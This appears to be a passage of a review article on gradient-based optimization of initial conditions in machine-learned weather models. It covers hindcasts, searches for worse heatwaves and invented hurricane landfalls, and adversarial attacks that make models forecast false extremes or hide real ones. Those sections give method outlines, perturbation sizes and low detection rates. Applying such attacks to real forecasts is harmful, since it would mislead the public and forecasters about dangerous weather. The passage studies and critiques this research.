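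Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if a model in which small-scale errors don't grow quickly can follow the real weather for a month, those errors may have only a weak influence on large weather systems, and their slow growth in learned models may not be a defect. Selz and Craig cite this as an alternative view but consider physics-based models more reliable on this question.

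Two further results from Hassanzadeh and colleagues count against the contrary reading. They trained networks to run the weather backward, predicting yesterday from today. In the real atmosphere, friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a physics-based model run backward soon breaks down. Yet one of the networks reproduced past weather usefully for 6.5 days. A learned model can evidently follow real weather where the physics gives no basis for doing so, so GraphCast's ability to follow the weather for 30 days is weak evidence about the atmosphere itself.

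The other result concerns Pangu-Weather's time step. With the 24-hour weights, small errors grow slowly and forecasts remain useful for 9.3 days. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour weights continuously, small errors grew much faster, in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, and forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days. As with their toy system, they attribute the 24-hour version's slower error growth and longer useful forecasts to training data that leave out fast processes. But the one-hour version also needs 24 times as many passes, each of which adds its own error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The researchers don't claim that the one-hour version shows the true butterfly effect.

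Vonich and Hakim have since become less confident, for a different reason. In their November 2026 study, the model with a new correction for each day followed the weather more closely than any of the others, but it also had the most freedom to fit the peculiarities of a single stretch of weather. They now say that because they can't separate meaningful agreement from overfitting, their earlier interpretation of the 30-day forecasts is uncertain, even though those forecasts used no model corrections.

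The 30-day result therefore holds for GraphCast, but what it means for the atmosphere remains open. Vonich and Hakim have proposed running optimized initial conditions in a conventional physics-based model. Small errors grow realistically in such a model, so if it also followed the weather well beyond two weeks, that would strongly support their interpretation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the physics-based model has its own errors, which the initial conditions were not adjusted to offset.

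## Can the method reach weather that never happened?

The hindcasts of the 2021 heatwave and of the 732 dates in 2020 all targeted weather that occurred. Such targets are favourable because the atmosphere had developed into that weather from a state close to ERA5. A storm that never formed might not be reachable from such a state. Steering a forecast requires choosing new targets, and the hindcasts provide little evidence of how many of those are possible.

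Hakim and Agrawal treat this as a problem of reachability, a term from the theory of dynamical systems. If a model M runs forward from the initial condition x₀, its reachable set is

R = { M(x₀ + δ) : size of δ ≤ ε }

The method can only reach forecasts that the model can produce when the change δ to the starting conditions stays within a limit ε. A larger ε enlarges this set of forecasts, and a longer lead time usually does too. Two studies have searched the set for extreme weather, both with NeuralGCM, which is only partly a neural network.

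### A longer, hotter heatwave

Whittaker and Di Luca tried to make the 2021 heatwave worse. They started NeuralGCM from ERA5 on 21 June, eight days before the peak, and ran it for 11 days. Their loss depends on the average temperature near the ground in the Pacific Northwest over the last five days:

L = β T_ref / T̄ + Σᵢ λᵢ (δxᵢ / x_ref,ᵢ)²

- T̄ is that average temperature, and T_ref is a typical temperature that removes the units. The first term shrinks as T̄ rises.
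- δxᵢ is the change to variable i in the initial condition, and x_ref,ᵢ is the variable's average magnitude there. The variables are temperature, surface pressure, humidity, cloud water, cloud ice and two quantities that together describe the wind.
- β and the λᵢ set the balance between more heat and a smaller change.

This loss keeps falling as the forecast gets hotter and includes no map of the desired weather, so only the penalty or the number of rounds limits the search. Whittaker and Di Luca ran the search once for 50 rounds and once for 75.

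The optimized heatwave was compared with 75 forecasts from a version of NeuralGCM that adds random variations inside its neural network. Intensity was measured as the average amount by which daily temperatures exceeded the local 99th percentile. By this measure, the optimized heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme of the 75 forecasts. The region's temperature peaked at 37.0 °C in the 50-round run and 38.9 °C in the 75-round run. Both runs gave heat and size the same relative weights, so the extra 1.9 °C probably came from the longer search, and more rounds might have added more.

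The optimized heatwave was still no hotter at its peak than the real one, which reached nearly 40 °C in ERA5. NeuralGCM's ordinary forecast from eight days ahead was about 6 °C too cool at the peak, so much of the added heat made up for that error. The optimized heatwave did last longer than the real one. In ERA5, the ridge weakened within a day or two of 29 June, but the optimized forecast kept the heat and the ridge in place through 1 July. The loss uses a five-day average, so prolonging the heat lowers the loss, as does raising the peak.

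The changes to the initial condition were much larger than in the hindcast of the same event. In the 75-round run, the largest were 4.99 K for temperature and 5.59 m/s for the east–west wind, compared with 0.81 K and 0.77 m/s in Vonich and Hakim's global optimization. Whittaker and Di Luca point out that their ensemble members differed from the ensemble mean by up to 7.60 K and 12.70 m/s. But those are the most extreme values anywhere in 75 forecasts, and typical maximum analysis errors are closer to 1 K and 1 m/s. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a change within the analysis error could have produced this heatwave.

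The heat developed plausibly. The changes to the initial conditions were mostly broad, and they grew into higher ridges and deeper troughs around the whole hemisphere, a pattern that usually accompanies severe heatwaves. Wind and humidity near the ground stayed within the range of the ensemble. When Whittaker and Di Luca repeated the optimization on a grid twice as fine, the result again exceeded all 75 ensemble members. Because they optimized again from scratch, this doesn't test whether the original changes would work on the finer grid. NeuralGCM also lacks the feedback between dry soil and hot air, which would probably have made the heatwave stronger. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend running the altered initial conditions in a conventional weather model.

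Whittaker and Di Luca also say the search took a third less computing than the ensemble, because it ran 50 rounds against the ensemble's 75 forecasts. That count leaves out the backward pass in each round, which takes at least about as much computing as a forecast, so the ensemble probably took less. The optimization's advantage is that it found a heatwave the ensemble had missed. Random searches can also find hotter heatwaves if they are large enough. Whittaker and Di Luca cite Erich Fischer and colleagues, who ran a climate model 500 times with slight numerical noise and found five-day averages of daily maximum temperature up to 2.9 °C above those of the original simulated event.

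### Sending Fiona to the US coast

Whittaker and Di Luca strengthened a heatwave that was already on its way. Hakim and Agrawal tried something harder, creating a landfall where none had occurred. They asked whether Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in September 2022, could instead have turned sharply west and struck the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012 on a course unique in the observational record. They call such a landfall a gray swan, meaning an extreme that is plausible but has not yet happened.

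Their loss has three parts:

J = (z − g)² + (αᵢ/N) Σ(δT)² + (αₜ/N) Σ(z₁ − z₀)²

- z is the forecast height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface at one grid point near the place where Sandy came ashore, and g is the target height, −1,000 m. This surface lies below sea level in a deep storm, and −1,000 m corresponds to a sea-level pressure of about 890 hPa.
- δT is the change to the initial temperature at each of N points.
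- z₁ − z₀ is how much the heights of the pressure surfaces change in the first hour, which is the penalty on noise.

The program rescales heights and temperatures before it computes the loss. The first part of the loss depends only on the pressure at one place and time, so the storm's path and structure had to come from NeuralGCM. The second part covers only temperature, so the program could change the wind without a direct penalty. Hakim and Agrawal did not let it change humidity or clouds.

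The forecast started at midnight UTC on 22 September, with the target set for 48 hours later. At that point, the control forecast had a storm of 976 hPa near Nova Scotia. After 1,000 rounds of optimization, the forecast had a storm of 919 hPa at the target off the mid-Atlantic coast, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. For the first 36 hours, this storm's track was similar to the control storm's. It then turned sharply west, and its central pressure fell by 33 hPa in 12 hours. The first 100 to 200 rounds of optimization mostly moved the storm to the target, and the later rounds strengthened it there.

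The storm's strength depends on the penalty weight αᵢ. The storm reached 896 hPa with no penalty on the temperature changes, 940 hPa with five times the standard weight, and 950 hPa with ten times the standard weight. Increases beyond 20 times the standard weight made little difference. The storm weakened gradually as the penalty grew, with no sharp point at which the target became impossible. But a tenfold increase in αᵢ doesn't make the changes ten times smaller. Hakim and Agrawal did not compare their changes with typical analysis errors, so we can't tell from the experiment how strong a storm is reachable with changes no larger than those errors.

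The changes inside a box around the hurricane and those outside it were applied separately to find out which mattered. With only the inside changes, the forecast resembled the control, except that the storm moved north more slowly. With only the outside changes, it produced a 954 hPa storm, much closer to the full result. The most important outside change weakened a trough in the jet stream upstream of the hurricane and moved it slightly west. The trough and the hurricane then began to circle each other and merged into one deep storm. In the control forecast, they interacted less and remained separate.

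The grid may exaggerate this contrast because its spacing of 2.8 degrees, or about 310 km, is far too coarse for a hurricane's core. The control forecast kept Fiona at 976 to 990 hPa, while the real storm stayed at 930 to 935 hPa. A model without a realistic core can't show how much changes to the core would matter. Hakim and Agrawal list this as a major weakness.

### A thousand random changes

Hakim and Agrawal tested whether random disturbances of the same size could also scatter the forecasts widely enough to include a storm like Sandy. They ran 1,000 forecasts from ERA5, each with a different random change to the temperature field that had the same mean-squared size as the optimized change. None of the forecasts came near the optimized storm in either position or strength. The storms were all weaker, and they differed mostly in how far they had travelled along the usual track.

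A simple calculation shows why random changes fail. Suppose a change to the initial condition can combine 10,000 independent patterns, and only one of them sends the storm to the coast. An optimized change can put its whole size into that pattern. A random change of the same total size spreads itself over all of them, so the useful pattern typically receives a share of

1/√10,000 = 1%

The best of 1,000 random changes would have about 3%, so it would need to be about 30 times larger to have the same effect. The real number of patterns is unknown, and the atmosphere doesn't respond this simply, but the calculation separates the size of a change from its direction. The direction is the particular combination of places the change warms, cools or otherwise alters.

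Hakim and Agrawal think that Sandy-like outcomes may lie close to many ordinary hurricanes. Forecasters might still almost never see one in an ensemble, because accidental errors rarely have the right pattern.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The random changes affected only temperature, whereas the optimization also changed the wind. Hakim and Agrawal matched the sizes of the two kinds of changes over an area between 40° and 60° W, east of their box around the hurricane. If the optimized changes were larger near the trough to the west, the random ones were too weak there. Random noise also tends to fade at first, so an ensemble built from patterns that grow, as weather services often use, would be a stricter test. But the gap was so wide that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

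### How general is the result?

Hakim and Agrawal repeated the experiment for four other Atlantic hurricanes without changing any settings. All five optimized storms were deeper than Sandy.

| Hurricane | Forecast length | Control forecast | Optimized forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 days | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 3 days | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 days | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
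| Maria (2017) | 3 days | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 days | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

The other four hurricanes needed even smaller drops in initial central pressure than Fiona, 0 to 4 hPa compared with 8 hPa, but the changes to the surrounding flow were about as large or larger. Hakim and Agrawal had picked storms that moved north over the western Atlantic in September or October, as Sandy and Fiona did, so success with all five is little evidence that the method would work for a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, or one with no trough nearby.

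The time available also limits what the method can reach. Starting Fiona's forecast a day later gave much the same storm. With only 12 hours left, the program could no longer divert the hurricane. It created a second storm at the target, while Fiona continued on roughly its usual track.

The result held on finer grids. Hakim and Agrawal ran the altered initial condition in versions of NeuralGCM with grid spacings of 1.4 and 0.7 degrees and obtained storms of 927 and 929 hPa, within one coarse grid cell of the original position. Each version has its own separately trained neural network, so the change didn't depend on a single network. But the versions share a design, and even the finest grid doesn't resolve the core of a hurricane. A high-resolution physics-based model would be a better test, which they leave to future work.

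The optimized forecast does not show whether the real atmosphere could produce this storm. The trough in the forecast cooled to −22 °C at the 500 hPa level shortly before the storm deepened. Weather balloons launched from Wallops Island, Virginia, since 1963 have never measured below −21 °C at that level on that date and hour, although a station farther inland has recorded −23 °C two days earlier in the season. The trough was at about the limit of past observations, and it also had to coincide with a hurricane. Hakim and Agrawal give no probability for this combination.

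Unprecedented weather may also be where learned models are weakest. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues that found physics-based models better than AI models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. NeuralGCM's physics solver may help it with such weather, so its results don't establish how a purely learned model would behave. Other researchers have tried to steer purely learned models toward chosen outcomes. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* targets altered rainfall, and Imgrund and colleagues, considering what an attacker might want, target false or missing extremes.

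Optimization also finds only extremes that lie near the original state. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using a diffusion model to fill in the 66 hours before a chosen final weather map. It generates 1,000 histories for each of three extremes. For the 2021 heatwave, every history began warmer than ERA5 and stayed warm, instead of heating up as the real atmosphere did. Lin and colleagues caution that not all the histories are physically realistic. This approach suits planners who want to know what could precede a disaster, but it is less useful for steering a forecast, because the altered initial condition has to stay close to the observed one.

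### Earlier searches with physics-based models

The idea of computing how to produce chosen weather is older than learned models and began with the hope of controlling real storms. In 2002, Ross Hoffman proposed that a series of small, precisely calculated changes could control the weather. He reasoned that if small differences grow into large ones, well-chosen small differences can produce a desired outcome. As forecasts and observations improve, the necessary changes should become smaller.

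In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues tried the calculation on two 1992 hurricanes, Iniki and Andrew. They used 4D-Var with a regional physics-based model and treated the unaltered simulation as the real weather. In one experiment, the target was a copy of Iniki moved to a different position. Hoffman and colleagues later recounted that the simulated hurricane reached that position after six hours, then continued parallel to its original track and missed the Hawaiian island of Kauai.

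For Andrew, they minimized damage instead of specifying a position. The fraction of property destroyed at each point depended on the wind speed U in metres per second:

D = ½ [1 + cos(π (90 − U) / (90 − 25))]

The damage function D gives no damage at 25 m/s, half at 57.5 m/s and total destruction at 90 m/s. The program multiplied D by the property value at each point, summed the results and searched for a small change to the starting conditions that reduced the total. In *Using 4D-Var to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner allowed the program to change only temperature. The changes reached 5 K near the centre of the storm and were about 1 K farther out. They shrank the area of damaging winds around Miami between the fourth and sixth hours, the period over which the loss was calculated. The winds then strengthened again.

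*A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control* found, in a related version of the experiment, that the changes upset the hurricane's symmetry and the storm weakened largely in place. The strongest changes in these experiments were inside the hurricane, whereas Fiona's forecast depended mostly on the trough outside the storm. The shorter time may explain part of this difference, because a distant trough can't arrive within six hours. Hoffman's team had suggested altering the large-scale winds several days ahead, because those winds steer hurricanes.

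The same calculation can serve forecasters who want to know how bad a storm might become. Hoffman and colleagues call this exigent forecasting and minimize

J = J_b + J_o + w J_d

where J_b and J_o are the usual 4D-Var distances from the background and the observations, and J_d represents the damage, with its sign chosen so that the search finds the worst case. The weight w sets how strongly the search favours damage. The final value of J_b indicates how likely the altered starting state is, an estimate that Hakim and Agrawal's hand-chosen penalty doesn't provide.

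Plotkin, Webber and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization*, connected the search to a probability. They used a 6 km version of the physics-based model WRF and allowed small changes every hour for 36 hours, with a penalty based on typical forecast errors. Their search deepened Hurricane Danny of 2015 from 970 to 962 hPa. They also ran 100 simulations with random changes drawn from the same error statistics. These had an average pressure of 971 hPa and a standard deviation of 3.2 hPa, and the deepest reached 964 hPa. The optimized storm was therefore

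(971 − 962) / 3.2 ≈ 2.8

standard deviations below the average, which is about a one-in-400 event if the pressures follow a normal distribution. The search took about as much computing as 30 ordinary simulations, and at most 63.

Random changes came within 2 hPa of the optimized result for Danny but nowhere near it for Fiona. Danny's forecast only had to deepen the storm by 8 hPa on its existing path, while Fiona's had to change the storm's course and deepen it by 57 hPa. Plotkin and colleagues also drew their random changes from realistic error patterns, which are more likely than noise to affect a storm. So the advantage of an optimized change over a random one depends on how unusual the target is and which kind of random change it is compared with.

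Plotkin and colleagues checked that their storms stayed within theoretical limits on hurricane intensity. When they searched for much deeper storms, the changes became so large that the model crashed. The crash put a practical limit on which storms they could reach in a physics-based model, but it doesn't prove that gentler changes couldn't produce the deeper ones.

### Changing the forecast and changing the weather

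Hakim and Agrawal altered Fiona's initial condition only in a computer, where a program can change millions of numbers at once, anywhere in the world, using almost no energy. Changing the air itself would take far more energy. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner estimated that the temperature changes in a similar experiment with Iniki would have required about 3% of the annual output of all US nuclear power plants.

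Hoffman's team imagined delivering the energy from solar power satellites, which would heat the air with microwaves. One satellite might supply 6 gigawatts. Based on US nuclear output at the time, roughly 780 terawatt-hours a year, a single satellite would have needed more than five months to deliver the heat that the simulation added instantly. The team expected changes found with finer models to need less energy, because halving the grid spacing had more than halved the energy required. They still estimated that control of large-scale weather was 40 to 50 years away.

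Any real intervention would also have to be much simpler than an optimized initial condition. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* describes Project Stormfury, in which aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to try to weaken them. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) notes that people can apply only very local, small and intermittent forces to the atmosphere, and it looks for changes that meet those restrictions. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) instead computes changes to temperature and humidity without specifying how they would be made, and its method works only for short periods and small changes.

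Interest in real control has nevertheless revived. Japan's Moonshot research programme aims to find ways to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050. In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun proposed making small changes repeatedly and adjusting them as the weather develops, which could address the fading effect that Hoffman's team saw with Andrew. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) describes a related idea, Weather Jiu-Jitsu, which would divert dangerous weather with small, well-timed disturbances. The study used a very simple model of chaos, and it describes searching for the best time, place and strength in a full atmospheric model as computationally impractical.

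Learned models make such searches easier to run, but the results apply to real weather only if the atmosphere responds as the model does. Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* describes one team's proposal to shift a storm's path by seeding clouds days ahead. The researchers tested the idea in simulations of Hurricane Sandy, the 2021 Texas freeze and an atmospheric river, partly with the learned model Aurora. If Aurora responds incorrectly to a small disturbance, seeding the real clouds might do nothing or have a different effect. Someone could still steer Aurora's forecast despite that error, because the forecast depends only on how Aurora responds.

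## Is a helpful change different in kind from an attack?

Someone who wants a learned model to forecast a false storm can use the same gradient calculation as a researcher who wants a better forecast of a real one. Their targets differ, as do the limits on the change and what each person has to know beforehand. Vonich and Hakim argue that their changes also work differently from an attack, and part of that argument is correct.

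### The same calculation with different targets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. Much of the early research concerned image recognition, where altering a picture very slightly can make a network misidentify what it shows. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, define the corresponding attacks on weather forecasts. With M for the model, x₀ for the initial condition, δ for the change and L for the loss, the helpful and hostile problems are:

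- **Helpful optimization:** minimize L(M(x₀ + δ), the weather that followed)
- **Targeted attack:** minimize L(M(x₀ + δ), the attacker's chosen forecast)
- **Untargeted attack:** maximize L(M(x₀ + δ), M(x₀))

An untargeted attack only has to move the forecast far from the control, M(x₀), while a targeted attack has to bring it close to particular weather. Helpful optimization differs from a targeted attack only in that it aims for the weather that later occurred, so an attacker who happened to choose that weather would be solving the same problem.

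Attackers also need to avoid notice, so they restrict δ. According to Deng and colleagues, a successful attack changes the forecast as intended at the chosen places and very little elsewhere. The altered input also has to stay close to the original and keep the usual similarity between values at neighbouring places and at successive times.

Researchers with harmless aims use similar restrictions because they want realistic initial conditions. Vonich and Hakim penalize roughness to keep out meaningless noise, while Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, penalize it so that a forecaster won't notice a patch on the map. So a smooth or small change is weak evidence of good intentions.

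Two studies steered forecasts of Hurricane Maria for different purposes. Hakim and Agrawal steered a forecast toward the US East Coast to study which extremes are possible. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) redirected the storm in a ten-day GraphCast forecast toward a region with many oil refineries, which they present as something an attacker might do to profit from disrupted energy markets. They assumed full access to GraphCast but not to the inner workings of the separate program that finds storm tracks in its output. Much of their method alters GraphCast's finished forecast, so only part of the study concerns initial conditions.

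### Vonich and Hakim's defence

Vonich and Hakim raise the concern that their optimization might be a form of adversarial attack on GraphCast, in that the changes might exploit flaws in the network regardless of intent. They give several reasons for thinking their method is less prone to this.

Vonich and Hakim's method differs from untargeted attacks in that it minimizes a loss rather than maximizing one, but targeted attacks also minimize a loss. Arif and colleagues, for example, minimize the squared difference between a forecast and the false weather they have chosen, which has the same form as Vonich and Hakim's loss. The direction is also partly a matter of notation, since maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative. Whittaker and Di Luca, who had no hostile purpose, made a heatwave hotter by minimizing a loss that falls as the temperature rises.

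Vonich and Hakim also point out that all 732 optimizations levelled off at a similar loss, which further rounds barely reduced. This is good evidence that the optimization works reliably and that the results don't depend on when it stops. But the loss in any optimization levels off if the model can't fully match the target, whether the target is true or false.

The uniform results may be slight evidence against the idea that the changes mainly correct the analysis. Analyses presumably vary a lot in quality, so correcting them should help some forecasts far more than others. But the reductions at day ten all fell between 77% and 91%. That narrow range is easier to explain if the optimization can compensate for whatever error is present, including GraphCast's own.

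A stronger argument is that a helpful change has to meet a much stricter requirement. Over a 14-day window, a single initial condition has to make GraphCast follow 56 successive states of the global atmosphere. An attack on an image classifier needs to produce only one wrong label, and an attack on a weather model may need only one extreme value at one place and time. With nearly eleven million adjustable numbers, many changes could produce a single result like that, including some that rely on a momentary glitch in the network. Far fewer could keep the whole forecast close to real weather for two weeks.

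This makes a crude exploit unlikely, but it doesn't show that the initial condition is closer to the truth. A version of GraphCast with adjusted weights also followed the real weather for ten days from unaltered ERA5 data. The number of states in a target doesn't affect whether the target is true either, since a long sequence of invented weather maps would be at least as hard to match.

Vonich and Hakim's last reason is that the changes form large, physically consistent patterns, such as the strengthened Hadley circulation. But that pattern is an average over all the dates and accounts for very little of the benefit. The changes specific to each date matter far more, and we can learn little about them from the average. The changes also show faint traces of GraphCast's internal mesh.

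The heatwave experiment better supports a difference in kind, because its benefit survived when the researchers removed all detail smaller than about 330 km. The attack in *FABLE*, by contrast, changes fine detail more than broad patterns. But changing broad patterns can also produce a false forecast. The change that sent Fiona to a fictional landfall on the US coast worked mainly by weakening and shifting a large trough.

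The word "adversarial" therefore covers two separate faults, exploiting a flaw in the model and leading to a false forecast. The Fiona result may have only the second fault, if NeuralGCM handled the trough realistically. Vonich and Hakim's changes lead to a true forecast, but some of them compensate for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim later kept only changes that also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast lost more than half of its improvement from the initial condition.

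Even a successful transfer wouldn't prove that a helpful change differs in kind from an attack, because adversarial changes sometimes work in models other than the one used to compute them, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. They also cite image-recognition research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that adversarial changes can use patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the right answer in the training data. A weather model could likewise respond to a real statistical relationship in ERA5 that has no direct physical cause. Vonich and Hakim argue only against "purely adversarial behavior", and the evidence supports that limited conclusion.

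### False extremes in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues studied attacks on GenCast at a grid spacing of one degree. They randomly chose 100 places from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the initial condition from two days earlier to make GenCast forecast false extremes of wind, temperature or rain. To allow for GenCast's randomness, they measured the median effect over five forecasts.

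The attacker has full access to the model's weights and can make small changes to the gridded initial condition anywhere on Earth. The changes to each variable must average zero, and their standard deviation can't exceed a set limit. The experiment doesn't include data assimilation, so it doesn't test whether false observations could produce the same changes.

With the largest changes allowed, the forecasts shifted on average by:

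- 30.7 m/s for wind speed averaged over 12 hours, almost enough by itself to count as hurricane-force wind
- 24.6 °C for temperature
- 221 mm for rain over 12 hours

The researchers called a forecast extreme if its departure from normal exceeded the 99th percentile of yearly maximum departures, averaged over the globe. The attack reached that level with about a third of the permitted increase in noise for wind and temperature, and less than a fifth for rain. Two older attack methods, designed for other diffusion models, failed to reach it for wind or rain within the limit, so the result depends on both the attack method and GenCast's sensitivity.

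The largest shifts don't look like realistic weather. In Ho Chi Minh City, one of the chosen places, a rise of 24.6 °C on a typical afternoon would bring the temperature well above 50 °C. At full strength, the attack evidently pushes GenCast into forecasts unlike anything in its training data. The smaller changes that only just reach an extreme are more worrying, because a forecaster might believe the forecast.

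### How large is the 0.25% limit?

Imgrund and colleagues describe their limit as a 0.25% increase in noise, relative to the background error. This could mean that the standard deviation of the added change is 0.25% of that of the background error. It could also mean that the total noise rises by 0.25%, which allows a much larger change because independent errors add as squares. If σ is the standard deviation of the background error and ε that of the added change, then

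√(σ² + ε²) = 1.0025σ

ε = σ√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07σ

On this reading, the change is about 7% of the background error. The researchers probably meant this, because their detection test adds the squares in this way and *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* gives the limit in the original program as 0.07 in normalized units. If the background error in temperature were 1 K, the added change would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 K. By the same formula, wind and temperature extremes required changes of about 4% of the background error, and rain extremes required about 3%.

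These changes are small but not negligible, and they can be larger in some places because the limit applies to each variable's standard deviation over the whole globe. A change confined to 1% of the grid points could be ten times as large there, or about 70% of the background error, and still stay within the limit.

The limit also affects how to read the detection results. Imgrund and colleagues gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing the normal amount of noise exactly, then tested whether the total variance was suspiciously high. The test detected about 3.1% of the wind attacks, 3.0% of the temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

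Those detection rates apply to changes just large enough to produce an extreme, while the average shifts of 30.7 m/s and 24.6 °C came from larger changes. Changes at the full limit raise the variance by about 0.5%. If the more than five million values were independent, chance would typically move the measured variance by only about 0.06%, so the same idealized test should detect the full-strength attack almost every time. Real errors are correlated and their normal size varies from day to day, which makes any such test much weaker. But the paper doesn't show that an attacker could get the largest effects and the lowest detection rates from the same change.

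### Hiding real events

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to remove extremes that GenCast had forecast correctly. For three past events, they altered the initial condition two and a half days before the peak.

For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in May 2020, the attack removed the forecast rain from the target area. The altered forecast was believable, with the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before landfall. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack moved the forecast landfall away from New Orleans to a place the researchers had chosen.

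The attack on the 2006 European heatwave forecast was less convincing. The researchers targeted only the eastern part, but the extreme heat disappeared from neighbouring areas too. Forecast temperatures around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C, which would look odd in midsummer. The researchers suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

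These are three selected cases, so they show that hiding an event is possible but not how often it would work. They also show that an attacker does not need to specify a whole weather map. As with Fiona, the researchers specified the outcome in a limited area, and the model generated the weather leading up to it.

### A second attack study, with larger changes

Arif and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, an early learned model from NVIDIA, to make its 24-hour forecast show the weather of 120 hours ahead. With no limit on the changes, the altered temperature forecast was closer to this false target than to the actual weather at 24 hours. Changing only the temperature near the ground gave a similar result. When they confined the changes to a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but didn't fully match the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring areas.

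Arif and colleagues describe their changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. The noise was large, however, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in standardized units. One such unit is normally a variable's full standard deviation over the globe and the year, which is roughly 20 K for temperature near the ground. The temperature-only change was 0.565 times the size of the noise, so its typical value was at least

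0.565 × 0.3 × 20 K ≈ 3.4 K

The change was probably larger, because the paper's formula counts noise in all 20 of the model's variables and this attack changed only one. A typical change of several kelvins is well above analysis error, so although the study shows that an attacker can choose FourCastNet's forecast, it is weak evidence that the attacker could do so unnoticed.

### Removing rain with and without realistic weather

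*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* makes the most direct comparison between attack-style changes and more realistic ones. The researchers are interested in weather control and wanted changes that might have a similar effect in the real atmosphere. They took all 219 extreme rain events over land in 2022 that met their threshold and that GenCast had forecast correctly. For each, they tried to reduce the rain within two degrees of the event in every direction.

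They compared an adapted version of Imgrund and colleagues' attack, which changes the atmospheric state directly, with a constrained method that guides GenCast while it generates the state. This guidance keeps the result closer to weather that is likely under the model. Both methods changed only temperature and wind, 12 hours before the end of the rainfall period.

The attack reduced the rain by 95% on average. The constrained method reduced it by 31% at its weakest setting and 85% at its strongest. In the example maps, the constrained method moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, which makes physical sense because neither method removed water vapour from the initial state, and the moisture has to go somewhere. The attack almost eliminated the rain over India and Mozambique, with no corresponding increase in the surrounding areas.

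That contrast comes from a few maps of the areas around the events. Over the rest of the globe, outside the target area, the attack disturbed the forecast far more than the constrained method did. Its root-mean-square error there, measured against the unaltered forecast, was nearly five times that of the strongest constrained setting. Another score compares where extreme rain occurs in two forecasts, allowing for small shifts, and equals 1 for a perfect match. The constrained method scored at least 0.96 outside the target area, while the attack scored between 0.47 and 0.58.

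The attack's changes were largest high in the atmosphere, which has limited influence on heavy local rain, while the constrained method's changes were concentrated in the lower and middle atmosphere, where such rain mainly forms. The researchers also found that the attack moved GenCast's internal calculations further from those it makes with ERA5 data than the constrained method did. This test somewhat favours the constrained method, which they designed to stay close to what GenCast has learned.

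They then added the same changes to GraphCast's input:

| Method | Rain reduction in GenCast | Rain reduction in GraphCast | Share of the effect that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95% | 48% | 50% |
| Constrained, weakest | 31% | 15% | 48% |
| Constrained, middle setting | 72% | 43% | 60% |
| Constrained, strongest | 85% | 56% | 66% |

The strongest constrained changes transferred best, but the difference is modest. At the weakest setting, the constrained changes kept no more of their effect than the attack did. The attack's extra disturbance outside the target area largely disappeared in GraphCast, where the two methods had similar errors. That disturbance seems to have been specific to GenCast, though about half of the attack's effect on the rain carried over to GraphCast.

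The constrained changes look more physical, but their transfer between models isn't enough to distinguish them clearly from an attack. Both models learned from ERA5, so they may share flaws. The researchers haven't yet tested the changes in a physics-based model, and they expect that test to be difficult because changes that are out of balance with the rest of the atmosphere may fade quickly there.

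Greater realism doesn't make a change harmless either. A forecast that moves dangerous rain to the next valley could mislead people more effectively than one that removes the rain. A method that makes changes more useful for research could therefore also make false forecasts harder to recognize.

### The studies side by side

The table compares studies that had a benign purpose with those that tested attacks.

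| Study | Target | Lead time | Size of change | Effect | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vonich and Hakim, 732 dates | Weather that occurred | 10 days | About equal to analysis error | Loss 86% lower | Pangu-Weather, squared error 21% lower on day 4 |
| Whittaker and Di Luca | Hotter heatwave | Up to 11 days | Largest changes about five times typical maximum analysis error | Up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme of 75 forecasts | No |
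| Hakim and Agrawal, Fiona | Invented landfall | 2 days | Not compared with analysis error | 919 hPa storm off the US coast | Only finer versions of the same model |
| Imgrund and colleagues | False extremes at 100 places | 2 days | About 7% of background error, averaged over the globe | Up to 30.7 m/s, 24.6 °C and 221 mm on average | No |
| Arif and colleagues | Weather of a later day | 1 day | Probably well above analysis error | Forecast closer to the false target than to the actual weather | No |
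| *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, attack | Less rain | 12 hours | Same stated limit as Imgrund and colleagues | 95% less rain | GraphCast, 48% less rain |

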